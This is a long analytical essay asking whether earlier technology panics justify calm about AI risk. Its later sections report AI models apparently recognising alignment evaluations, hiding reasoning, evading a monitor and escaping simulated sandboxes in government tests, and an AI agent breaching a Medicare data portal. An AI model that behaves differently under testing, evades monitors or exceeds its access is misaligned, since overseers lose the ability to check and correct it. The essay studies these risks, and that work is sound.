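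In 1990 Britain passed a comprehensive law that required fertility clinics to have a licence, limited research on embryos to the first 14 days, and told clinics to consider a child's need for a father before treating a woman. In 2008 Parliament replaced the need for a father with a need for "supportive parenting". It did so partly because researchers had found that children without fathers at home could do well, but Parliament had also changed its view of what kind of family a clinic should help to create. Kass had feared in 1971 that IVF would weaken the link between marriage and having children. He was largely right that the link would weaken, though IVF was only one cause, and many people welcome the result.

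His forecast about designer babies has partly come true in the United States. Snead (2024) reports in *What It Means to Be Human* that 73 percent of American clinics offer to screen embryos for sex. Some couples select an embryo whose tissue will match a sick brother or sister, and one company has offered to estimate an embryo's chance of a low IQ. Britain forbids clinics to select a child's sex except to avoid disease. Accepting IVF therefore did not make the later steps inevitable, because they also depended on each country's laws.

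Some moral objections to a technology persist. In 2025, 87 percent of Americans still called human cloning morally wrong, according to Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors*. Kass had complained in 1998 that films, jokes and new reproductive practices had "softened up" the public to it, and had quoted Dostoyevsky's line that man gets used to everything. Acceptance can also fall. The share of Americans who found birth control acceptable dropped from 90 percent in 2025 to 83 percent in May 2026, and acceptance of cloning animals reached a record low of 27 percent, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. One year's drop may not last, but these figures are evidence against the view that morals always adjust to technology.

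A critic could answer that sex selection is itself the corruption, and that people fail to see this because they have been corrupted. The critic may be right, but still has to show that sex selection is wrong. Pointing out that our grandparents would have disliked it is not enough, because they may have been mistaken.

### Photography and the right to be let alone

Early cameras needed such long exposures that people had to sit still for a portrait. The sitter usually had an agreement with the photographer and could sue for breach of contract if the photographer sold copies without permission. By the late 1880s anyone could buy a hand-held camera and photograph a stranger in an instant. The stranger had no agreement with the photographer, so they could not sue for breach of contract.

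In 1890, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* that snapshots and newspapers had "invaded the sacred precincts of private and domestic life". They asked courts to recognise a general right to privacy, a "right to be let alone", that would not depend on a contract or on damage to property.

The law came slowly and protected only some of what they wanted. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose face had appeared on thousands of flour advertisements. The public was indignant, and the next year the state made it illegal to use a person's picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Georgia's supreme court recognised a right to privacy in 1905, in a case about an insurance advertisement. But the press kept much of its freedom. In 1953 the California Supreme Court held that a magazine had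 not invaded a couple's privacy merely by publishing a photograph of them embracing at their market stall in Los Angeles.

Thierer's main example of successful adjustment is photography. He says people quickly made the camera part of ordinary life while developing manners to restrain those who misused it. This could mean either that privacy was protected or that people came to expect less of it.

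Adaptation reduced one real violation of privacy, since the law still stops companies from putting a stranger's face on a bag of flour. But strangers and security cameras now record us in public far more often than anyone did in 1890. People object to this less than they did then, and most put up with it. Some have changed their minds about whether being photographed in the street is a wrong. Others may still dislike it but see no point in complaining, which isn't a change in moral judgement.

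But people have kept some expectations of privacy. In 2013 Google began selling Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, and people soon called its wearers "Glassholes". Many of those who objected had cameras in their own phones. They could usually see when someone was pointing a phone at them, but could not easily tell whether Glass was recording. Warren and Brandeis had made a similar distinction between sitting for a portrait and being photographed secretly. Nickel and colleagues add that Glass gave rise to several ideas of privacy at once, some of which concerned being in public or making memories rather than controlling information. A single question about whether people "care about privacy" would not reveal these differences.

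The law has also continued to change. In March 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that state law did not forbid secretly photographing up women's skirts on trains, and within two days the state made it a crime. Legislators would hardly have acted so fast if the public had stopped caring how people use cameras.

### The exchange between Sacasas and Thierer

In 2014, Thierer answered two pieces of advice from Michael Sacasas. One was a warning that getting used to a change does not prove it harmless. The other was that writers should not cite old worries to dismiss new ones, because a problem does not disappear when we learn that our ancestors had it too.

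Thierer accepted the logic of both but thought they might discourage useful inquiry into how people have repeatedly adjusted to disruptive technologies. He proposed adding a sentence to the advice about old worries, saying that how people and institutions coped with them deserves serious investigation. He also argued that living through a change is valuable because people gain wisdom from it, including from their mistakes. He suggested that, without an agreed standard for judging the outcome, the two sides might settle for the verdict "something gained, something lost".

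Sacasas's logical point and Thierer's proposal for research hardly conflict. A historian can study how people got used to cameras without deciding whether they should have. They disagree more about how much weight to give the judgement of people who have lived through the change. Thierer is right that these people know things the first critics could only guess, such as whether IVF children would be healthy. But they may know less about what the technology replaced. Somebody who has never walked through a town without cameras can't easily say what was good about it. The phrase "something gained, something lost" is only useful if we say what was gained and lost, and by whom.

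### A country under total surveillance

A hypothetical country puts cameras and microphones in every room and keeps the recordings forever. When the system starts, 80 percent of the population opposes it. Sixty years later, 90 percent approve, and nearly all of them have lived under it since birth. Does their approval show that the first generation was wrong?

It depends on why 90 percent of them say they approve, which the survey result alone doesn't show. They may have learned that the police solve nearly every murder and that no official has ever misused a recording. The first generation did not know this, so the approval would be based on better evidence. Or they may never have had a private conversation and so not know what they are missing. Or they may hate the system but say they approve because they know they are being recorded.

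The US Supreme Court considered a version of this problem in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Since 1967, the Court has limited warrantless searches where a person expects privacy and society considers that expectation reasonable. In *Smith*, it imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People would stop expecting privacy at home, and a rule based only on their expectations would then protect nothing. The Court said that in such a case judges would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

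Kass raised a related doubt about cloning. A grown clone might say he was glad to have been made, but Kass questioned whether someone whose makers had designed and raised him according to a plan would be independent enough to consent freely, even afterwards. Taken too far, this argument would discredit everyone's opinions, since all parents shape their children, including the opinions of the people who first opposed the cameras, who had also been brought up to value what they knew.

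A fairer test would treat both upbringings alike. John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Suppose 1,000 people from the monitored country swap places for three years with 1,000 people from a similar country without surveillance. All of them then say which country they prefer, in secret and unmonitored. If most people in both groups prefer the monitored country, that is good evidence in its favour. If each group prefers the life it grew up with, both the 90 percent approval and the original 80 percent opposition reflect upbringing. The test would still be imperfect, because three years may be too short to lose old habits.

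Later approval therefore counts for more when people can safely disagree, know the technology's real effects and have some experience of the alternative. Those asked must also include the people the technology harms. Public approval of IVF meets these conditions fairly well, since most people still conceive without it, opponents speak freely, and adults conceived through IVF can say what they think of it. Approval of cameras in public places meets them less well, because few people can now try living without the cameras. These conditions can't settle the dispute about discarded embryos, because embryos can't give an opinion and people disagree about whether an embryo can be wronged.

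## Which explanation the optimist's argument needs

The alarms about passenger lifts, saccharin and leaded petrol all faded, but people had made lifts safer, saccharin had probably been harmless all along, and leaded petrol went on damaging children. An optimist who cites faded alarms as a reason to be calm about AI has to say which of these cases AI is likely to resemble.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

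1. Many earlier technologies set off alarms.
2. Most of those alarms faded.
3. They faded for a particular reason, such as the harmlessness of the technology.
4. The same reason will apply to AI.
5. Therefore the alarm about AI will end the same way.

Optimists usually state the first two premises and the conclusion. Premise 3 requires evidence about harm in the past cases, and premise 4 requires evidence about AI. The conclusion is also vague, because "end the same way" can mean at least four things.

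| Conclusion | What it means for AI | Explanations of past fading that support it |
|---|---|---|
| No real danger | The feared harm would be slight even if nobody acted | Harmlessness |
| Handled anyway | Harm will stay small even if everyone dismisses the alarm | Harmlessness, or adaptation that would have happened without the alarm |
| Handled if people respond | Harm will stay small provided that people act on the alarm | Harmlessness, or any successful adaptation |
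| Worry will pass | People will stop expressing concern | Any of them, including habituation, displaced attention and moral revision |

The conclusions get weaker from top to bottom, so an optimist can't use good evidence for a lower one to establish a higher one.

Writers rarely say which conclusion they mean. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, calls the existential panic that greets new technology unnecessary and overblown, which comes close to saying there is no real danger. The Washington Examiner predicted only that the worry would end.

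City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been*, an older opinion piece, combines two conclusions. The first is that the fear of mass unemployment or other widespread hardship has "never once proved correct", and the piece cites Britain growing rich after the Luddites burned down textile mills. But the Luddites feared for the good jobs in their own trade, and a country can grow rich while its stocking knitters get poorer. The second is that people will handle the danger. The piece blames alarmists for failing to imagine how societies and markets will adapt, and its argument depends on people having decades to learn to control AI, as it expects they will.

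Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued in 2023 that people would be able to handle AI if they responded to it. He wrote that "we didn't ban cars" but adopted speed limits, safety standards and drunk-driving laws (Fortune, 2023). Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also use road collisions to show how societies adapt to the risks of new technology over time.

The full title of Schlott's commentary makes a different claim, that technology "Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". This may be true of cars, but they still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A technology can do more good than harm even if the harm is large and people could have prevented more of it.

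An optimist can also reach different conclusions about different fears. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discusses the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Someone might believe that AI poses no real danger of extinction but that AI-assisted fraud will stay under control only if governments and banks respond to it.

### How much fading can tell us

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change our beliefs. To compare harmlessness with adaptation, we start with the odds we gave them beforehand and multiply by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under the other:

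P(harmless | faded) ÷ P(adapted | faded) = [P(harmless) ÷ P(adapted)] × [P(faded | harmless) ÷ P(faded | adapted)]

The vertical bar means "given that". If alarms about harmless technologies fade 90 percent of the time, and alarms about technologies that people made safer fade 85 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 85, or about 1.06. Someone who started with even odds would favour harmlessness by about 1.06 to 1 after seeing an alarm fade.

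The table below adds habituation and two more pieces of evidence. All the percentages are invented. The observer starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely, then learns one fact at a time.

| What the observer learns | Chance of this if harmless | If adapted | If habituated | Belief afterwards: harmless / adapted / habituated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm faded | 90% | 85% | 80% | 35% / 33% / 31% |
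| Investigators find little harm today | 95% | 90% | 5% | 52% / 46% / 2% |
| They still find little after the precautions end | 95% | 10% | 50% | 89% / 8% / 2% |

The fading of the panic hardly changes the observer's beliefs. The count of harm nearly rules out habituation, and ending the precautions distinguishes harmlessness from adaptation. (The 50 percent under habituation allows for investigators who missed the harm once and may miss it again.) Different starting beliefs would change the final figures, but the fading would still change the observer's beliefs very little.

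Fading does count against a fourth possibility, that the harm was real, nobody fixed it and people kept objecting. If such alarms fade only 20 percent of the time and an observer initially gives each of the four possibilities a 25 percent chance, learning that the alarm faded would lower the probability of the fourth to about 7 percent. But the other three would share the difference almost equally, so the observer still wouldn't know whether the technology was safe. The alarm about AI has not faded, so an optimist cannot yet apply even this evidence to AI.

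If a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every society that looks back will find that all past extinction alarms were false, however large the risks were. One way around this is to count near misses. If a field has one disaster for every hundred near misses, ten near misses in a period suggest roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster. Historians can list near misses for nuclear war, but nobody has a comparable ratio for an AI takeover.

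This difficulty doesn't excuse every failed forecast of catastrophe. Mueller quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. Many people would probably have survived such a war and could have said that Morgenthau was right. Since he called the war unavoidable, he can't claim that his warning helped prevent it. His forecast was wrong, but that alone doesn't show whether the risk in 1979 was small or the world was lucky.

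### One hundred faded alarms

Imagine that historians have investigated 100 faded alarms and agree about what happened in each case. These numbers are invented too:

- 40 technologies were harmless.
- 15 were dangerous, but ordinary incentives contained the danger. Companies wanted to keep their customers and avoid lawsuits, and would have fixed the problem without any alarm.
- 20 were dangerous, and people contained the danger because of the alarm.
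- 25 went on doing harm after people stopped complaining.

Of the 100 cases, 40 posed no real danger. Ordinary incentives contained another 15, so the claim that a danger will be handled anyway is true of 55. The claim that it will be handled if people respond is true of 75, and the claim that worry will pass is true of all 100.

An optimist could truthfully say that 75 of these 100 alarms ended with little harm. But if people had dismissed every alarm for that reason, only 55 would have ended that way. The 20 dangers that people contained because of the alarm would also have done harm, raising the number of harmful technologies from the 25 that nobody contained to 45.

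We can see which numbers matter most by moving ten cases at a time.

| Change | No real danger | Handled anyway | Handled if people respond | Worry will pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 40 | 55 | 75 | 100 |
| Ten harmless cases were really contained by ordinary incentives | 30 | 55 | 75 | 100 |
| Ten cases credited to ordinary incentives were really contained because of the alarm | 40 | 45 | 75 | 100 |
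| Ten cases credited to the alarm really left continuing harm | 40 | 55 | 65 | 100 |

The "handled anyway" column is the relevant one for deciding whether alarms can safely be dismissed. It stays the same if a problem thought harmless turns out to have been fixed because of ordinary incentives, since dismissing the alarm would have been safe either way. It changes if the alarm, rather than ordinary incentives, turns out to have prompted the fix. For Y2K, whether banks would have repaired their software without the publicity therefore matters more than how dangerous the bug was.

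The last column never changes because the historians chose only alarms that had faded. If they added 25 alarms that never faded, all about dangers that nobody has yet contained, "worry will pass" would be true of 80 percent of the 125 cases, and "handled anyway" would fall from 55 to 44 percent. Dangers that never caused an alarm would still be missing, and nobody knows how many there were.

Counting cases also ignores how bad the harms are. People can't tell in advance which kind an alarm is, so suppose they must respond to all 100 or to none, and each response uses one unit of resources. Responding to all of them uses 100 units and prevents 20 harms, which is worthwhile if the average harm prevented is worse than losing 5 units. If responding made a difference in only one case, that harm would have to be worse than losing 100 units. Taking alarms seriously can therefore make sense even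 if most are false.

Because human extinction would be such a large loss, this arithmetic can seem to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Some critics of AI alarm compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous harm that almost certainly won't happen. Defenders reply that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is nothing like the stranger's threat. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which has to be estimated before the arithmetic can be done.

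### What coffee can prove about AI

In 2024 Scott Alexander tried to work out why people find the argument convincing. He had read a social media thread about the "coffeepocalypse" that used old fears about coffee to make fears about AI look silly. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

Alexander considered several more generous readings of the argument and found a problem with each. People may mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They may mean that the world has never ended, but many of the old alarms predicted mass death rather than extinction, and mass death has happened. Or they may cite one false alarm to show that alarms can be false, which is true but refutes only people who were completely certain.

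Alexander then noticed a similar argument on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible, but one sceptic's mistake proves no more about AI than one false alarm does.

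Coffee is not a clear case of a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise before England's Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Whether that was a harm depends on what one thinks of the revolutions.

Alexander ended by admitting that he still did not understand the people who make the argument, and his readers offered several defences. The most persuasive treats the coffee story as a reason to trust experts less. A person who can't judge the technical arguments may worry about AI only because famous scientists do. Learning that respected people have raised false alarms before should then make her less worried.

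Suppose she first puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent. She hears the scientists' warnings and assumes experts are ten times as likely to give such a warning when the danger is real, so her estimate rises to about 17 percent. If she then learns that experts often warn about harmless things, she might reduce that factor from ten to two, and her estimate would fall to about 4 percent. This reasoning is sound and could remove most of her concern.

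However, past mistakes cannot lower her estimate below the 2 percent she started with, because they make the warnings less informative without providing evidence that AI is safe. The mistakes also have to come from people comparable to today's experts, and one reader objected that in the coffee story they came from monarchs and sellers of alcohol.

Other readers defended the argument as a starting point. They said that people have made dire predictions about almost every new technology and nearly all were mostly wrong, so we should begin by assuming that a new alarm is wrong and then look at the evidence about AI. This method is reasonable, but it requires a measured rate of false alarms. Fewer than half of the warnings that Mazur re-examined were false, so the starting point for warnings in general should be much closer to even odds. A prediction of human extinction should start at a far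 lower probability than an ordinary health warning, but that is because extinction is such an extreme outcome.

One defence was that threats often come to nothing when the people describing them stand to gain from the fear, and that AI companies might profit from making their products sound powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right, since sincere experts have been wrong before.

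### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world" at some point. A supporter of AI safety work then searched for those predictions and published the results in an essay in early 2025.

Victorian doctors worried that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain and cause sudden violence, and railway by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. But the essayist found no credible prediction that trains or electricity would end the world. New Yorkers feared overhead wires with good reason. In 1889 a current killed a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, and his body hung smouldering in the wires above the street for most of an hour.

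Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole. Physicists had examined the danger and agreed there was none. The essayist had hoped to find a similar consensus about AI but could not find one.

The essay concludes that in past panics either nobody credible predicted the end of the world, or some laypeople did while experts were largely unconcerned. If so, optimists can't simply apply the record of trains and electricity to the fear that AI will cause human extinction. The record may still be relevant to more ordinary fears about AI, such as accidents and lost jobs.

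The conclusion is too sweeping, though, because the essay covers only a few technologies. Morgenthau was a leading expert in international politics when he predicted nuclear war. Kitson also recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might take control and reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". That warning is much closer to today's fear than anything people said about trains.

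The 1940s alarm about computers is an odd example of a false alarm, because the computers of the time could not have taken control of anything and the newspapers were worried about what later machines would become. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had already considered how to control a machine much smarter than people. According to openparliament.ca, he also conceded that many people who warned about past technologies had been wrong, though some had been right, as with nuclear weapons. The old warning about computers and the current one about AI are largely the same, so an optimist who uses the first to refute the second is assuming that the warning was false.

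Critics also accuse AI safety advocates of making false predictions of their own. At the same conference, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The essayist asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and nobody gave one that qualified. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were probably sympathetic to AI safety, so this is only weak evidence that no such predictions exist.

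The replies did include proposals for strict rules that now look excessive. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, recommended demanding controls on models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if they had seriously harmful aims. By one estimate, Meta had already released a model above that threshold. The essayist calls the threshold a mistake but not a failed prediction, because people can take precautions against something they think unlikely.

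That distinction is correct, but it shouldn't protect advocates from all criticism. If a group keeps recommending strict controls on models that turn out to be safe, we have some reason to think it overestimates the risk, even if it never predicts a disaster. We would judge a doctor the same way for repeatedly ordering surgery on healthy patients.

The essayist proposes that if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf. That outcome would damage their credibility as forecasters, but it would not show that such an AI would be harmless if it arrived later.

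### Does an appeal to adaptation undermine itself?

If people made earlier technologies safe because somebody raised the alarm, the optimist's argument seems to defeat itself. People who hear that society always adapts stop worrying, and then stop doing what made it adapt. In the invented example, the audience hears that 75 alarms ended well and dismisses the next 100, of which 55 end well.

Gates's change of tone shows how much this kind of optimism depends on people responding to the danger. In 2023 he expected people to manage AI as they had managed cars. In August 2026 he told Axios (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026) that "on the current course and speed" there was a very high chance of a net negative outcome. He thought governments were not preparing and had no coordinated plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had also told reporters that the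 industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control. Someone who believes a danger will be handled if people respond should become more pessimistic when they don't.

Gates's second reason, in *Guest essay*, is that analogies with past innovations are misleading, because people have no experience of a technology that spreads so quickly or can think like a human. He therefore rejects premise 4 for AI. He still borrows from history when he proposes an international body with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation. This is consistent, because a past success can suggest what to try without giving much assurance that it will work again.

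Optimists can fairly answer the charge of self-defeat by pointing out that much adaptation needs no public alarm. Courts applied existing negligence law to lifts, and carmakers installed some safety equipment before any rule required it. Companies also repair faults that drive customers away. Where such ordinary incentives are strong enough, calming the public does no damage, and optimists are right to conclude that the problem will be handled anyway.

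Those incentives work best on harms that have already happened to someone who can complain. They may be much weaker for a new, severe danger that is still years away. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases where people had acted on a severe, complex problem at least a decade ahead, without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their work was succeeding. The researchers investigated 20 leads and found no clear example, though six might qualify on further study. They spent only 10 to 20 hours searching, so they may have missed some.

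Szilard was the best case they knew. He patented the nuclear chain reaction and had foreseen its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* reports that other scientists showed little interest in the danger for at least five years. Szilard acted without public alarm or pressure from customers or courts, but he was plainly alarmed himself. His secrecy did not prevent the atomic bomb.

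An optimist could reply that the public can relax as long as specialists like Szilard worry. This may be true of faults that engineers can repair on their own. It is less plausible when the remedy requires a law or a treaty, because politicians usually need some public pressure before they act. An optimist who tells everyone to relax may also be relying on other people to ignore the advice.

The remaining reply is that excessive alarm does harm too. City AM mentions that Parliament banned gig mills, machines for finishing cloth, in the sixteenth century, and that the hosiers' guild drove the inventor of a better knitting frame out of Britain. Many people now think that fear of nuclear power kept countries burning coal for longer than necessary. People who spread an alarm may also have something to gain from it. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans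 that his rival's alternating current was deadly, though he seems to have believed it.

These harms are a reason to match the response to the evidence, but not to dismiss an alarm before anyone has checked it, since checking usually does little harm compared with a ban. After accidents like the one that killed Feeks, New Yorkers demanded that the companies put the wires underground, not that the city give up electric light.

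## Whether society can adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies

New Yorkers in 1889 were well placed to deal with the wires that killed John Feeks. The accident killed one man and left the city intact. People in the street could see what had happened and knew an electric current had caused it. The companies needed time to string new wires, so the city had time to make them bury the old ones.

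People can hope to handle an AI danger by trial and error, as they handled lifts and boilers, if it meets the same four conditions: society must survive the first failures, notice them, trace them to their cause and spread a remedy before the harm outgrows it. AI has so many uses that no single answer covers them all. A chatbot that makes someone ill with an invented recipe meets all four conditions, but an AI that took power from humanity would fail at least the first.

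### The case for continuity

ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) briefly argues that AI resembles earlier technologies. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s and machine learning from the 1950s, and ITIF attributes the recent leap to more data and cheaper computing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. ITIF accepts that AI's risks are real but expects people to manage them as they managed the risks of every important technology, through evolving rules, practices and refinements.

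An idea's age is a poor guide to its dangers, though. People had used lead for thousands of years before General Motors put it in petrol. To support its argument, ITIF would need to explain what will slow AI's effects enough for the rules to evolve.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies with major effects, such as electricity. They divide progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only move so fast, and most of the benefit and harm comes at the end. Factory owners waited nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station for electricity's full gains in productivity, because they had to redesign their factories around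 it.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue of little use when the doctor hasn't yet spotted the illness. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

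This slowness gives customers, courts and regulators time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety is often good for business. Of the four self-driving companies they compare, Waymo is the most cautious and the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the market alone to keep products safe. They list industries, including steamboats, in which companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them pay for the harm.

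A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they infer continuity with the past too quickly from gradual effects, which may be gradual only at first. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast AI 2027, disputes the speed limits themselves. It also rejects the claim that people can control an advanced AI without giving it the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more weight to possible exceptions. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, though it acknowledged in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan made the exception part of the main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".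 He gives recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, as an example. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) introduced his position as the view that past technologies have left us a road map.

### Could society survive the error?

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the classic reason why society might not be able to adapt to every danger as it did to earlier ones. It defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle car crashes, epidemics and even world wars by living through them, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Bostrom therefore concludes that society must foresee such dangers and pay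 to prevent them. He adds that institutions and attitudes formed by other disasters may fail here, because nobody has ever experienced a disaster of this kind.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step, which follows from the definition. People disagree about whether AI could cause such a disaster and, if it could, whether we would learn enough from smaller failures in time. Bostrom accepts that we can sometimes learn this way. Small asteroid impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the danger of large ones. But he thinks most of the serious risks have no milder version to learn from.

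Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI is one of these. They say engineers can study an AI safely only while it is too weak to overpower people, but the test that matters comes when it is strong enough to do so, after its situation and abilities have changed. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot retrieve for repairs after launch. The builders of a failed probe can try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second attempt at superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

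Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from the small failures. They argue that an organisation will not let an AI make important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible steals them or breaks traffic laws, its makers will switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by an AI as an engineering problem, since its developers can examine its internal workings and put other defences around it.

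They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The label is fair, but a speculative risk can turn out to be real. An AI is also harder to study than an asteroid, because it may behave differently when it is being tested.

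That difference became important in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A driving examiner has a similar problem. Candidates know they are being tested, so the examiner learns how well they can drive but much less about how they drive when no one is assessing them.

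The result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, because a record of good behaviour in minor tasks and tests is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way when more was at stake. It doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also requires that a capable AI's first serious failure outside the laboratory would be final, and nothing that happened in 2026 establishes that. A gap between testing and use isn't enough, since cars also behave differently on the road than in the workshop, and people learned from that gap because most crashes were small.

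Bostrom's alternative, prevention, also has a weakness, because foresight is often poor. In 2002 he listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, such as bacteria-sized robots that could eat the biosphere. Nuclear war was second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. A government that had followed his list would have started with machines that still do not exist. He may yet prove right about them, but governments trying to prevent disasters have to choose which predictions to act on.

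### Would anyone notice?

Society would survive most AI harms, so adaptation to them depends on the other three conditions. One of these is visibility, where AI starts with an advantage over leaded petrol because a company can record everything its systems do. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or a second program can read it and intervene.

That advantage is shrinking. The AI Security Institute's December report says that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Because they were following instructions, the experiment measured their ability, not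 their inclination. Still, the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Investigators of road crashes did not have this problem, because better cars did not make crashes harder to count.

A failure can also be known to some people but not to those who most need to know. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

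The delay is a worse sign for society's ability to adapt than the damage. For about three months, the government could not investigate, warn other agencies or look for the same weakness elsewhere. Researchers had been recommending a remedy, compulsory incident reporting, since at least 2024, and even people who disagree about superintelligence tend to support it. Steamboat passengers were in the same position after 1836, when engineers had worked out what to do but nobody yet made the owners do it.

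### Could anyone trace the harm to AI?

When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone knows which company made it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, whose recommendation algorithms people blame for many social ills. Researchers still disagree about how much of the blame is deserved, the companies have had little reason to change, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

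In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) are less hopeful. They think AI often contributes to harm far less directly and predictably than smoking or greenhouse gases do. Even with smoking, measures to reduce the harm came decades after it was widely understood.

Suppose a thousand employers use the same AI system to sort job applications, and it wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 good candidates. The employers still fill their posts, and each rejected candidate gets an ordinary letter and assumes that someone else was better. Many thousands of people across the country lose work they should have had, but none of them knows of a reason to complain about AI or go to court. Only someone with records from many employers could find the pattern.

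Some defences work without anyone tracing the harm to AI. A fraud victim may never learn whether a person or a program wrote the message, but an email filter can block it either way. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on this point. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rather strengthen filters, browsers and staff training than rely on the model to refuse. Tracing harm to AI therefore matters most where the main remedy is to hold somebody liable, and less where potential victims can protect themselves.

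### Would the remedy arrive in time?

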